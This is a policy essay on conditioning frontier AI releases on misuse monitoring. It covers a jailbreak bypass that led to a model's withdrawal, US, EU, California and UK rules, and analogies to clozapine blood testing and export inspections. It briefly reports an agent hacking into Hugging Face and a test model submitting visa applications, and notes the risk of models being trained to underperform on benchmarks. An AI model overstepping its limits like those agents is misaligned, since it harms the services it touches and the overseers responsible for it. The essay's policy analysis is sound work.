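Anthropic said that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to some jailbreaks, and Herrera and Nolan report that many experts agree and know of no technical fix. A rule that made companies withdraw a model whenever someone found a way past its safeguards would therefore resemble the SEC's demand for "novel and beyond" resistance to manipulation, which no bitcoin fund ever met.

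An administration official gave Axios a narrower standard. The official said other companies' models weren't national security threats because they didn't surpass Mythos's level, and that anything at that level or above would have to go through the administration. This answers part of the objection, since weaker models could still go on sale with imperfect safeguards. But each company's next flagship would soon reach that level, so a standard that applied to one company in June would apply to several within a year. By December even the downloadable Kimi K3.1 Pro had roughly matched Mythos 5 in some of the tests by Britain's AI Security Institute.

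The official's answer also doesn't address Anthropic's objection, which was about what the bypass let people do. The bar is based on what Mythos can do with few safeguards. If eight weaker models gave the same help, the bypass added almost no risk, however dangerous the model behind the safeguards was.

A better argument for the government was that a small weakness may be a sign of larger ones. Amazon's researchers found theirs within two days of the release, and officials couldn't know what a determined attacker would find with more time. Anthropic could reply that the US government, the British institute and others had spent thousands of hours testing before the release without finding a method that unlocked a wide range of dangerous help.

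Monitoring matters most when nobody knows whether a serious bypass exists. A regulator would then want to know how quickly the operator would notice one and could respond. Anthropic trained and deployed its new classifier in less than three weeks. In Clymer and colleagues' simulation, a month was fast enough. Neither side's public account covers how quickly Anthropic would have caught a real attacker.

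The objection turned out to be wrong as a prediction. Fable 5 returned even though Anthropic still maintained that no model could be made fully resistant to jailbreaks, and other companies kept releasing models. The government had evidently accepted imperfect safeguards, but it didn't say how imperfect they could be, so the next company whose safeguards were bypassed would have little more guidance than Anthropic had.

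The order's legal basis was also doubtful. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, told Herrera and Nolan that it was on "very shaky legal ground" because the powers it relied on were never designed for publicly accessible AI systems, especially those people use over the internet without receiving a copy. The order might also conflict with the constitutional protection of speech, since courts have treated published computer code as speech. The government lifted the controls after 18 days, which left these doubts unresolved. The SEC, by contrast, had explained its reasons at length before a court rejected them.

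### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June, a week before the release, President Trump signed an executive order on testing advanced models. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up two things.

One was a classified set of benchmarks for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The other was a voluntary framework under which developers could:

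- ask the government whether a model they were developing was covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners
- work with the government to choose the partners who would get early access.

The 30-day review period comes before a model goes to trusted partners, such as power companies or banks, which would use it to strengthen their defences. The public might have to wait longer. The order sets no minimum, so a two-day review would also comply.

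This section of the order ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for releasing AI models. Developers may decline to take part, and the order contains no penalty for releasing a model the government objects to.

The order's release provisions cover models based only on how good they are at hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological virus would not be covered for that reason. The provisions also don't depend on whether a developer has good safeguards or would notice an attack. Other parts of the order address misuse less directly, through measures such as a clearinghouse to find and patch software flaws and an instruction to prosecutors to prioritize hackers who use AI.

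Because the benchmarks are secret, developers can't train their models to do badly on them, and attackers can't use them as a guide to what the best models do well. But outsiders also can't check whether the NSA applies the same threshold to every company, and the SEC lost to Grayscale in court over that kind of inconsistency.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the arrangement could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short. It adds that storing sensitive details about models in federal computer systems could make those systems a target.

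### The framework nobody outside has read

Officials finished the framework in August and decided not to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers and who may read it as still unclear. Even the companies involved were working partly from memory, because officials didn't let them scan or photograph the final document.

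The known details come from people who attended the meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 4 August, reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. It excludes open models. Officials from various parts of the administration would review the models, and they asked companies to submit versions as close as possible to the planned release.

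That request makes sense for judging safeguards, which developers often add or adjust late in their work, but any test before release reveals little about monitoring.

The framework includes some monitoring, but not of customers. During the 30-day review, the developer would store the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and keep detailed logs of who used it. These measures could reveal a spy or a careless employee, but they would end before any customer used the model.

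The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done*, published on 26 June 2026, argued that the order had in practice created an involuntary licensing system, citing the withdrawal of Fable 5 and the government's request that OpenAI limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the same argument in more detail. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

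Under Carpenter and Ezell's definition, approval regulation requires a regulator that can demand tests and refuse permission. The order provides for neither power. But in June and July the government kept one company's models off the market and persuaded another to delay a launch, and a developer deciding whether to cooperate would have known about both. "De facto licensing" fairly describes those weeks, but it fits the whole industry less well, because many companies with less advanced models appeared likely to fall outside the framework.

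The Center for American Progress accepts that the government should be able to stop a model, and that another administration might have restricted Mythos too. It objects that officials can use this power in secret, against companies they dislike, and without settled criteria. It wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. On the day it lost Fable 5, Anthropic similarly wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process set out in law.

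Secrecy also creates a problem for a monitoring condition. A developer can hire reviewers, keep logs or check identities to meet a requirement it has read, but it has less reason to pay for monitoring if it can't tell whether officials will take that monitoring into account.

### Europe, California and Britain

The EU AI Act (2024) doesn't require companies to get approval before releasing a general-purpose model, but it gives developers extra duties if their model has "systemic risk". The Act presumes this if training the model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These developers must test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. They must also keep the models secure and report serious incidents. The European Commission can later ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

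The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which companies may sign to show that they comply, comes closer to a condition on release. Companies that sign promise to go ahead only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable, and to report their reasoning to the EU's AI Office. They also promise to keep gathering evidence about the model after release, and to report incidents by deadlines that depend on severity. The first report of a serious disruption of critical infrastructure is due within two days.

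The European system therefore gives monitoring the largest role. But the developer decides whether the risks are acceptable, and monitoring is one of many considerations. The code lists filtering requests and watching for misuse as examples of safeguards, and a developer may choose others.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, known as SB 53, relies mainly on disclosure. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also publish a report on each new model by the time they release it. They have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, but only 24 hours to alert the authorities if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state can fine a company for breaking its own plan, but it cannot block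 a release on the grounds that the plan is weak.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's draft federal bill of autumn 2026 uses the same figures. Thresholds like these leave out harm spread across many small incidents. In the earlier break-in illustration, the total yearly harm exceeded the model's benefits, but no single break-in caused more than $10 million in harm. A single-incident threshold would cover the catastrophe case, where monitoring is least likely to be good enough, but miss the break-ins, where monitoring could justify approval.

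Britain has no comparable law. The House of Commons committee wanted the government to have the power to restrict or halt a model. A minister with that power would have to decide, as Lutnick had to in June, whether a particular weakness is serious enough to justify cutting off every user. Regular reports on misuse would help with that decision, so the power would be much more useful if the government also received monitoring data.

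### American proposals since September

The Senate draft described earlier would let the federal government block certain models. Stan names the negotiators as John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. As of mid-September, they hadn't published a text. They were still discussing how much power the government would have, and the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted to require developers to work with government experts on testing their models.

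The draft federal bill would also override state AI laws. If these included SB 53, the government could gain the power to block models just as that law's incident reporting requirement disappeared, unless the bill replaced the requirement. A government that seldom hears about misuse would have to rely mostly on tests done before release to decide whether to block a model.

The negotiations will have new leaders in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*). Thune and Cruz will then no longer control the Senate's agenda.

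In a policy framework of June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed that developers of the most capable models test them for a defined set of catastrophic risks. Its chief executive went further on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, lists five elements for a federal law:

- assessments of each model's risks
- testing and auditing
- "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a developer with access like an employee's
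- "speed limits" on using AI to build better AI
- measures to control the overall pace of progress.

Amodei's speed limit would make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and has delayed part of the training of its next model by at least six weeks. A wait gives people time to find problems, but its length is fixed and doesn't depend on whether they find any or on whether anyone can stop misuse. A monitoring condition would instead end the delay once the operator had shown that it could detect and stop misuse.

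Embedded evaluators are closer to a monitoring condition, though they watch the developer and not its customers. An evaluator with an employee's access could check whether anyone reads the misuse alerts and how long a dangerous account stays open. That would reveal much of what a government tester can't learn from a model before release. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and Amodei says a White House accord with the industry recommended similar steps for other companies.

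The table compares what each rule or proposal depends on. The European and Californian laws use the amount of computing in training as a proxy for capability.

| Rule or proposal | Capability | Safeguards | Monitoring of misuse | Imminent harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 directive | Yes, at the level of Mythos | Yes, after the bypass | No | Officials alleged a threat without giving details |
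| Executive Order 14409 | Yes, for hacking | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act and code | Decides which models are covered | Yes | Partly, through incident reports and evidence after release | Not required |
| California's SB 53 | Decides which models are covered | The developer's own published plan | Incident reports only | Shortens the reporting deadline |
| UK committee's proposal | Not settled | Yes, for irreversible releases | Not settled | A possible reason to halt a model |
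| US Senate draft | Yes, the most advanced models | A duty to design against catastrophe | None reported | Not settled |
| Anthropic's bill and Amodei's principles | Yes, frontier models | Through tests and audits | Of developers, by embedded evaluators | The bill has thresholds of $1 billion or 50 people |

None of these would let an operator release a model by demonstrating an ability to catch misuse. The monitoring requirements are mostly duties to report what has already gone wrong. Capability is easier to test, because officials can measure it before release with a set of tasks and a few weeks of access. They would need staged attacks on a live service to judge monitoring, and no government has yet made such attacks a condition of release.

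### Oversight that loosens in stages

A medical pilot in the state of Utah comes closer to tying access to observation than any of the rules for frontier models. On 5 October 2026 the company Nolla Health began using an AI system to issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin, and the state's approval sets three levels of supervision:

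1. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients.
2. A physician reviews each decision afterwards, up to the 500th patient.
3. From then on, a physician checks a weekly sample.

Utah's approval limits the product to a short list of treatments, which keeps the harm from any single mistake small, and includes reviews meant to show how often mistakes happen. The state is mainly guarding against malfunction, since few people would try hard to get acne cream dishonestly. A regulator could use the same approach to expand access to a hosted model in stages.

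The physician can stop a bad prescription for the first 100 patients, but after that, the patient may already be using the medicine by the time the physician finds the mistake. With acne cream, the doctor can telephone the patient and the harm will usually be minor. If a regulator loosened its supervision in the same way for a model that is good at hacking, it would move from preventing attacks to investigating them.

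These patient numbers are also better for revealing common errors than rare ones. If the AI made a serious mistake in 1% of cases, there would be about a 63% chance of seeing at least one in the first 100 patients, and the first 500 would almost certainly include one. If the rate were one in 1,000, there would be a 61% chance of seeing none in the first 500, and supervision would loosen anyway. Deliberate misuse of a general-purpose model can be far rarer than that, and attackers may wait until the close scrutiny ends. Detecting no misuse in the first few months would therefore be poor evidence of safety, so a staged approval for such a model should widen access only after the operator has caught a required share of simulated attacks.

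### Models that the public never uses

Most of these rules apply when a company releases a model, but the company's own staff may have been using it for months by then. They may have a version without the safeguards that customers get, as the Glasswing partners did with Mythos 5. A rule tied to public release doesn't address misuse of that version by an employee, theft by an intruder, or malfunctions during development, such as the 20 visa applications that one of Anthropic's test models submitted to the State Department.

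Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 9 September, found that the final White House framework had no process for companies to report publicly on incidents that advanced models cause before release. The omission became obvious after an OpenAI agent hacked into the model repository Hugging Face. Axios added that state laws didn't cover what had happened, and that Congress hadn't decided what counts as an incident or who should investigate one. The federal task force issued its order on security incidents in October, a month after the article.

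A strict condition on release could make the problem worse. If approval takes longer, the most capable models remain available only to their developers for longer, and a company that expects a refusal can keep using a model internally to write software or train its successor. Fewer outsiders would then be looking for flaws. The framework's limits on employees' access during the review address a small part of this problem, but they last at most 30 days and apply only if the developer agrees to take part.

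Some rules already cover internal use as well as release. SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and to send the state regular summaries. Their published plans must also explain how they review their safeguards before deciding to use a model extensively inside the company. The preamble to the EU AI Act states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to its duties, although many of the details depend on when a company places a model on the market. Amodei's waiting period is aimed at internal use and would apply even to a model that was never released to customers.

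Monitoring should be easier inside a company than among the public, because the developer knows who its employees are and owns the machines they use. But the company would be monitoring itself, and it would have good reasons to keep an embarrassing incident quiet. A monitoring condition could take effect when a developer first gives a model to more than a small test team. It could require logs that an embedded evaluator can read without asking the managers whose project is under review.

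## What does a monitoring condition cost, and who bears it?

The $5 million a year in the earlier examples covered only the operator's own spending on monitoring. A monitoring condition can also make customers wait months for a product or lose one they rely on. Users give up privacy when a company stores their conversations, and small developers have fewer customers over whom to spread the expense. Two American programmes have run long enough to show how these burdens arise. One made the supply of a psychiatric drug depend on registered blood tests, and the other makes foreign companies' access to American technology depend on inspections.

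### Blood tests before every supply of clozapine

Clozapine is the only drug the FDA has approved for schizophrenia that other drugs fail to control. In rare cases it causes severe neutropenia, a near-total loss of the white blood cells that fight infection. Sarpatwari, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Physician Experiences With and Perspectives on Clozapine Prescribing*, recount that soon after clozapine went on sale in Finland, 18 of 2,000 patients developed the condition and eight died. To win FDA approval in 1989, the manufacturer set up a compulsory blood-testing programme.

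From 2015 a single programme covered every manufacturer. According to the FDA's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for Clozapine Products* (2024), it had four steps:

1. Doctors and pharmacies took training and registered, and doctors enrolled their patients.
2. Each patient had a blood test before starting, then one a week for six months, one every two weeks for the next six months, and one a month after that.
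3. The doctor sent the results to the programme's administrator.
4. The pharmacy checked with the administrator before handing over more clozapine.

*Discontinuation of the Clozapine Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy* explains that the pharmacy had to withhold clozapine if the results were out of date. Patients therefore had to keep meeting the condition for as long as they took the drug.

The tests themselves probably save lives. Finland's eight deaths amounted to 4 per 1,000 patients. Among 6,488 US veterans who started clozapine between 1999 and 2023, neutropenia probably caused two deaths during patients' first course of treatment, or about 0.3 per 1,000. Better treatment of infections may explain part of the difference.

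It is much less clear how much the registration and paperwork added. In the first six months, when patients should have had about four tests a month, the median was 2.1 a month in one set of insurance records and 3.1 in another. About a fifth of patients in the second set had no recorded tests, although such records miss some tests done in hospital. Deaths were still rare, and the FDA could not say how much the programme itself had reduced the risk.

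By then the programme had been only partly in force for nine years. The merger of six older programmes in 2015 caused website faults and long telephone waits, as did a change of administrator in 2021. The FDA responded by letting pharmacies dispense clozapine without the full checks, because a sudden gap in treatment can be dangerous. The agency first cited an estimate that full enforcement could delay or stop treatment for more than 45,000 patients a year. In a correction, the FDA (2024) replaced it with a count of 64,208 patients who had received clozapine through exceptions to the rules. Strict enforcement might have affected that many patients, but the count does not measure harm.

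Other patients never started clozapine. Just under 148,000 Americans got it from outpatient pharmacies in 2023, while between 814,000 and 1.2 million probably met the medical criteria for it. The programme accounts for only part of that gap, because clozapine's other side effects and a shortage of psychiatrists also keep use low. But going without the drug can be dangerous. In a two-year trial of patients at high risk of suicide, 24% of those on clozapine made a serious attempt or went into hospital because one seemed imminent, compared with 32% of those on the other drug. At those rates, about 80 more patients would have such a crisis for every 1,000 who miss out on clozapine. Worst Pills, Best Pills, a consumer guide to drug safety, cites an FDA literature review that put severe neutropenia at about 1% of patients, with up to 6% of those cases fatal, which is less than one death per 1,000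 patients.

Sarpatwari and colleagues surveyed 196 physicians who had prescribed clozapine. About two-thirds thought the benefits of the programme's blood-test requirement outweighed its drawbacks, but 60% said it often delayed treatment. The survey left out the doctors most likely to have found the programme intolerable, those who had stopped prescribing clozapine or never started.

In November 2024 the FDA's outside advisers voted 14–1 that doctors and pharmacies no longer needed to document the tests through the programme, according to the *Final Summary Minutes of the Drug Safety and Risk Management Advisory Committee* (FDA, 2024). Most expected doctors to keep testing. Some thought doctors would miss tests but considered untreated schizophrenia the greater danger. The dissenter would have kept a simpler version of the programme for the first 18 weeks of treatment, when the risk is highest.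 The FDA (2025) ended the programme on 13 June 2025 but still tells doctors to do the same blood tests.

Preusch, Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of 2025 REMS discontinuation on clozapine prescribing*, found that the rate of new clozapine prescriptions has since risen from a monthly average of 9.9 per 10,000 eligible patients to 15.0. The increase was gradual, and the share of patients taking the drug rose only from 6% to 7%. The evidence that the FDA's decision caused the increase is weak, because the number of new prescriptions in the database fell slightly and the rate rose because the number of patients fell faster. The study also did not measure infections or deaths, so it cannot show whether ending the programme was safe.

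The FDA kept the duty to monitor patients on clozapine but dropped the requirement to prove monitoring before each supply. An AI regulator could likewise require the operator to monitor a biologist's account without making the biologist renew an accreditation every month to keep using the model. Monthly renewal would resemble the requirement the FDA dropped, and would add the risk that a lapse in paperwork could halt a laboratory's work.

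The FDA could trust doctors to keep testing patients on clozapine because doctors want their patients to survive. An AI company has weaker reasons to look for misuse, so dropping the requirement to prove that monitoring happens would be riskier for AI than it was for clozapine.

### When a foreign government refuses inspections

The Commerce Department, which suspended Fable 5 in June, had already run its own monitoring condition for years. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of sensitive technology and sends officers to some foreign buyers to see whether the goods are where they should be. In China, these visits, called end-use checks, need the government's cooperation. By October 2022 Beijing had not allowed one for more than two years, an official said in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024).

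That month BIS began to penalise the companies it could not inspect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce to Remove 33 Parties from the Unverified List* (2023) sets out two deadlines:

- If a foreign government's inaction prevents a check for 60 days after BIS asks for it, BIS can put the company on its Unverified List. Exporters can then no longer use exemptions from licensing when they sell to it.
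- After another 60 days, BIS starts the process of moving the company to the Entity List, which can cut it off from American goods almost entirely.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022) acknowledged that a company could end up on the Entity List through circumstances "outside of its own control". For example, a university willing to open its laboratories to American officers cannot make its government let them in. Getting off the list is also harder than getting on, because a committee of several departments adds names by majority vote but removes them only by unanimous vote.

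The policy worked quickly in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Adds 36 to Entity List* (2022) announced that the bureau (BIS) had checked and cleared 25 Chinese organisations by mid-December. BIS completed more than 130 checks in China in the first year. The end of China's pandemic lockdowns also helped. Matthew Axelrod, then head of export enforcement, said in The Star's *Senior US official praises China’s cooperation on export controls for technology transfers* (2024) that the lockdowns had made checks difficult to arrange. But the first clearances came within ten weeks of the policy, which suggests that the deadlines mattered too.

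The same policy produced no such cooperation in Russia. BIS moved nine Russian companies from the Unverified List to the Entity List in December 2022, and eventually moved the rest. The threat works on a government that wants its companies to keep buying American technology. If the government doesn't care, or is at war with an American partner, its companies lose access.

BIS can defend this by arguing that the risk is the same whether the company or its government blocked the inspection. Either way, the buyer may have passed the machine to an army. For the same reason, an AI regulator could refuse to approve a model whose monitoring it cannot inspect, even if the developer is willing to allow it.

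Anthropic and OpenAI came close to this position when the White House asked them to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute. If British law had required the institute's tests before release, the companies would have lost the British market because of a request from Washington. Peirce's complaint that the SEC had set a standard no bitcoin fund could meet would apply here too, except that the obstacle would be another government.

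Two features of the BIS policy would make such refusals more bearable. The first penalty is mild, which gives the company time to lobby its government, and a successful check clears the company's name. An AI regulator could similarly limit a model to a small group of identified users while an inspection is pending, and refuse approval only if the obstruction continues.

### When the regulator cannot keep up

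BIS is stricter about companies meeting its 60-day deadlines than it has been about meeting its own. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined the checks BIS had opened on goods already shipped to China and Hong Kong.

| Fiscal year | Exports to China and Hong Kong | Checks after shipment | Exports per check |
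|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1.57 million | 84 | 18,600 |
| 2021 | 2.07 million | 84 | 24,600 |
| 2022 | 2.02 million | 62 | 32,600 |
| 2023 | 1.91 million | 238 | 8,000 |
| 2024 | 1.79 million | 174 | 10,300 |

The figures from before the new policy are above zero probably because they include Hong Kong and checks that officers never carried out. Of the 642 checks, 99 were still open months or years later. Officers had never carried out 23 of these. Most of the other 76 had taken place, but staff had not filed the results on time. As a result, 13 Chinese parties with unsatisfactory results stayed off the bureau's watch list.

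A second audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), looked at checks meant to stop goods from reaching Russia and Belarus. Staff chose shipments to check by searching millions of records, largely by hand. One employee searched records going back 12 months, while another went back five years. Most of the staff interviewed did not know or use the bureau's guidelines for picking the riskiest cases. Two similar companies could therefore face quite different chances of an inspection, depending on who did the search.

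Licences were also slow. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *Annual Report to Congress* gives an average of 62 days in 2025 and stresses that this is well below the legal benchmark of 90. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat and persistent critic of the administration, compared the 62 days with 38 in 2023 in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). She also cited reports that BIS was holding routine applications indefinitely.

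Both can be right, because the average covers only applications that BIS has processed. An application still pending after a year doesn't affect it. Warren's comparison also leaves out when the increase happened. The bureau says the average was already 60 days in 2024, so nearly all of the increase came before the current administration took office. The bureau's duties had grown too. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, notes that BIS took over controls on certain firearms in 2020 and then made greater use of controls on Russia and China.

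An AI regulator could block products in the same way without refusing any. Suppose it can test 10 models a year and receives 15 applications. After two years, 10 models are in the queue and a new applicant must wait a year. Open-weight models trail the best hosted ones by only a few months, so by the time the regulator approved a monitored model, criminals could already have downloaded one just as good. Honest customers would lose a year of use, and the delay would prevent very little misuse.

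This can happen without anyone intending it, because officials get blamed when a model they approved helps an attacker, but seldom when customers go without a useful one. A government that wanted to stop a product could also do so by leaving posts empty. A company would find that hard to challenge, because a slow regulator gives few reasons for a court to examine. Grayscale, by contrast, beat the SEC by challenging the reasoning in a written refusal.

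Deadlines are the obvious remedy for delay, but missing them needs to have consequences. BIS is already required by law to decide a licence application within 90 days or refer it to the President, and according to Warren's letter it has let applications run past that limit. For a model whose worst misuse resembles the network break-ins, a missed deadline could lead to provisional approval for a limited number of users. Automatic approval would be reckless for a model that might help someone cause a catastrophe, so in that case a regulator that misses the deadline should have to pay for an outside test and explain the delay publicly.

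If the regulator publishes the detection rate it requires and the staged attacks it will use, a developer can run the same attacks and publicly show that it passes. Any remaining delay is then clearly due to the regulator's schedule. When the regulator refuses approval, it should also say who could fix the problem, whether that is the developer, a cloud host, a foreign government or the regulator itself.

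Accredited private monitors could add capacity, but the clozapine programme shows the risk of relying on just one. A private administrator ran it for the manufacturers, and when they changed administrators in 2021, patients across the country risked losing their medicine. With several accredited firms, a developer could switch if one failed. But developers would tend to pick the most lenient firm, so the regulator should assign the firm and pay it from a common fund.

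### Private conversations and identity documents

Monitoring puts the privacy of many people who have done nothing wrong at risk, because their stored conversations could be stolen or obtained by court order. At a billion conversations a year, the 30-day storage period that Anthropic uses for Fable 5 would keep about 82 million on file at any time. A one-year period would keep the full billion, about 12 times as many. Longer storage does help investigators, because some of the misuse Anthropic has found unfolded over weeks. Any fixed period will be too short for some cases and longer than needed for nearly all others.

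Identity checks carry a similar risk. If Anthropic had collected passports, it might have kept Fable 5 running for Americans in June, but it would then have had to protect the passports. People without documents would lose access, as would some people with good reason to stay anonymous, such as a journalist writing about a violent government. The checks would still miss criminals who use stolen accounts, and might lead investigators to the accounts' innocent owners.

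Monitoring burdens researchers in sensitive fields more than it does other users. A virologist who knows that an investigator may read their drafts might avoid the model, or avoid the subject. Nobody has measured how often that happens with AI. The clozapine advisers thought that paperwork had discouraged doctors outside specialist centres from prescribing the drug, which suggests that even a modest burden can drive people away from legitimate work.

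People also want stored records for other purposes. The FDA studied clozapine using insurance claims filed to pay medical bills. Few patients would object to that, but they might object if immigration officers searched their chatbot conversations or a former spouse's lawyer obtained them. A government that can withdraw a company's approval could also press the company to watch for lawful speech that officials dislike. In *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) warns that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and puts constitutionally protected expression at risk.

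Supporters of monitoring have several replies, and each deals with part of the problem.

With automated review, people read very few of the conversations. In the earlier illustration, software cut 100 million conversations to about 58 cases for investigators. This protects users from nosy employees. It helps less if someone objects to any machine judging what they write, and false alarms still block innocent users.

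Regulators can ask for totals instead of conversations. The FDA collects totals through its Sentinel System, which analyses health insurers' records. To protect patients, the insurers withhold any count below five, so the system works well for common events but badly for rare ones. For example, the FDA could report only that "about half" of confirmed cases of severe neutropenia involved cancer or chemotherapy. Totals can also mislead. Nine of the ten cases that doctors had coded as severe neutropenia had no blood test to confirm them. An AI regulator that received only the number of bans or alerts could also mistake unconfirmed cases for real ones, and it could learn little about the gravest kinds of misuse, which are also the rarest. It would need to read a small sample of full case files, with the names removed.

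Limits on access can reduce the harm from storage. An operator could store identities separately from conversations, log every time an employee opens a file, and require a court order before giving user data to the police, except in an emergency. A law could forbid using the records for anything except investigating serious misuse. These limits protect users only as long as governments respect them, so there is good reason to delete the data early too.

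An operator has to screen every request to know which ones are dangerous, so it can't monitor only high-risk uses. Offering separate products works better. A general model that refuses advanced virology requests could have light screening and short data retention, while scientists who want the full version would agree to closer monitoring. Most people would then keep their privacy, and the burden would fall on those who gain the most from the dangerous abilities.

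### Large developers and small ones

Some of the cost of monitoring grows with the number of users, but much of it doesn't. A company needs classifiers, investigators and staged attacks whether it has a thousand customers or a million. The $5 million from the earlier examples would be 0.5% of the revenue of a company that earns $1 billion a year, and half the revenue of one that earns $10 million. Large operators also see more misuse, so they have more examples for training their classifiers. They would reach a required detection rate more easily, even if the regulator set the same rate for everyone.

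Large companies may also learn the rules first. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House showed its unpublished framework to a selected group of companies in August and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked for it to be published. Developers who have read the framework can build a model and its safeguards to suit it, while others may find out what officials want only after they have paid for development.

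The usual reply is that only the most capable models need to meet the condition. Very few companies make such models at any one time, and they can afford reviewers. A start-up that sells a homework helper would have no new duties. This answers most of the objection for now, but a fixed threshold will cover more companies each year. Any small company can already rent machines and offer customers Kimi K3.1 Pro, which rivals Mythos 5 on some hacking tests. Raising the threshold as the best models improve would spare those companies, but it would also exempt models as dangerous as the ones the rule first covered.

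Small companies could instead buy monitoring from the cloud platform that hosts their model. The platform already checks who pays and can spread the cost of investigators over many customers. But several cloud companies also develop AI or invest in companies that do, and Amazon does both. A start-up that buys monitoring from such a company might have to let a competitor see its traffic. A regulator could require platforms to keep their monitoring staff apart from their AI teams, or it could accredit independent firms to do the monitoring.

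### How monitoring decays after approval

A company's monitoring can be excellent on the day of approval and much worse a year later. Investigators leave, traffic grows, and attackers find new ways around the classifiers, but none of this changes the written procedures the regulator approved.

BIS managers learned of their 99 neglected checks only when the auditors told them. The bureau's computer system could not send reminders, so supervisors had to open each record to see whether anyone had dealt with it. The clozapine programme's own reports covered only doctors who took part, and showed them keeping closely to the testing schedule. Insurance records, which also included patients treated outside the programme, showed far fewer tests. An AI operator could likewise report that its staff had reviewed every alert while its classifier missed more and more attacks.

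Regular staged attacks would reveal this. If the operator that caught 190 of 200 attempts in the earlier example catches only 170 in the next round, the drop is very unlikely to be chance, and something has probably gone wrong. With only 50 attempts per round, the same proportional drop could easily be chance. The testers should vary their methods each time, or the company will learn only to pass the test.

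Tests should also follow each case to the end. The auditors at BIS found that staff had often carried out inspections but failed to act on the results. For an AI service, the equivalent is an alert that nobody reads or a banned user who returns the next day. A useful test would record how long the operator took to stop the attacker, whether the attacker got back in, and whether the operator made any report it owed to the authorities.

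The break-in example, in which monitoring prevented $63.6 million of losses a year, helps show how often to test. If the monitoring collapsed at a random time and criminals noticed at once, an annual test would discover the collapse after six months on average, by which time the extra losses would be about $32 million. Testing every three months would reduce the average delay to about six weeks and the extra losses to about $8 million. If the chance of a collapse in any year is one in ten, the three additional tests would save roughly $2.4 million a year on average, which is probably more than they would cost even if a team of expensive specialists ran them.

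A regulator also has to be willing to act on a bad result. The FDA had the power to enforce the clozapine rules throughout those nine years but chose not to, because patients would have lost their medicine. An AI regulator would face the same pressure once hospitals and banks depended on a hosted model. It would be much easier to close the service to new customers, or to switch off only its most dangerous abilities until the operator passes another test, than to withdraw it entirely. The operator would then have more reason to believe that the regulator would act.
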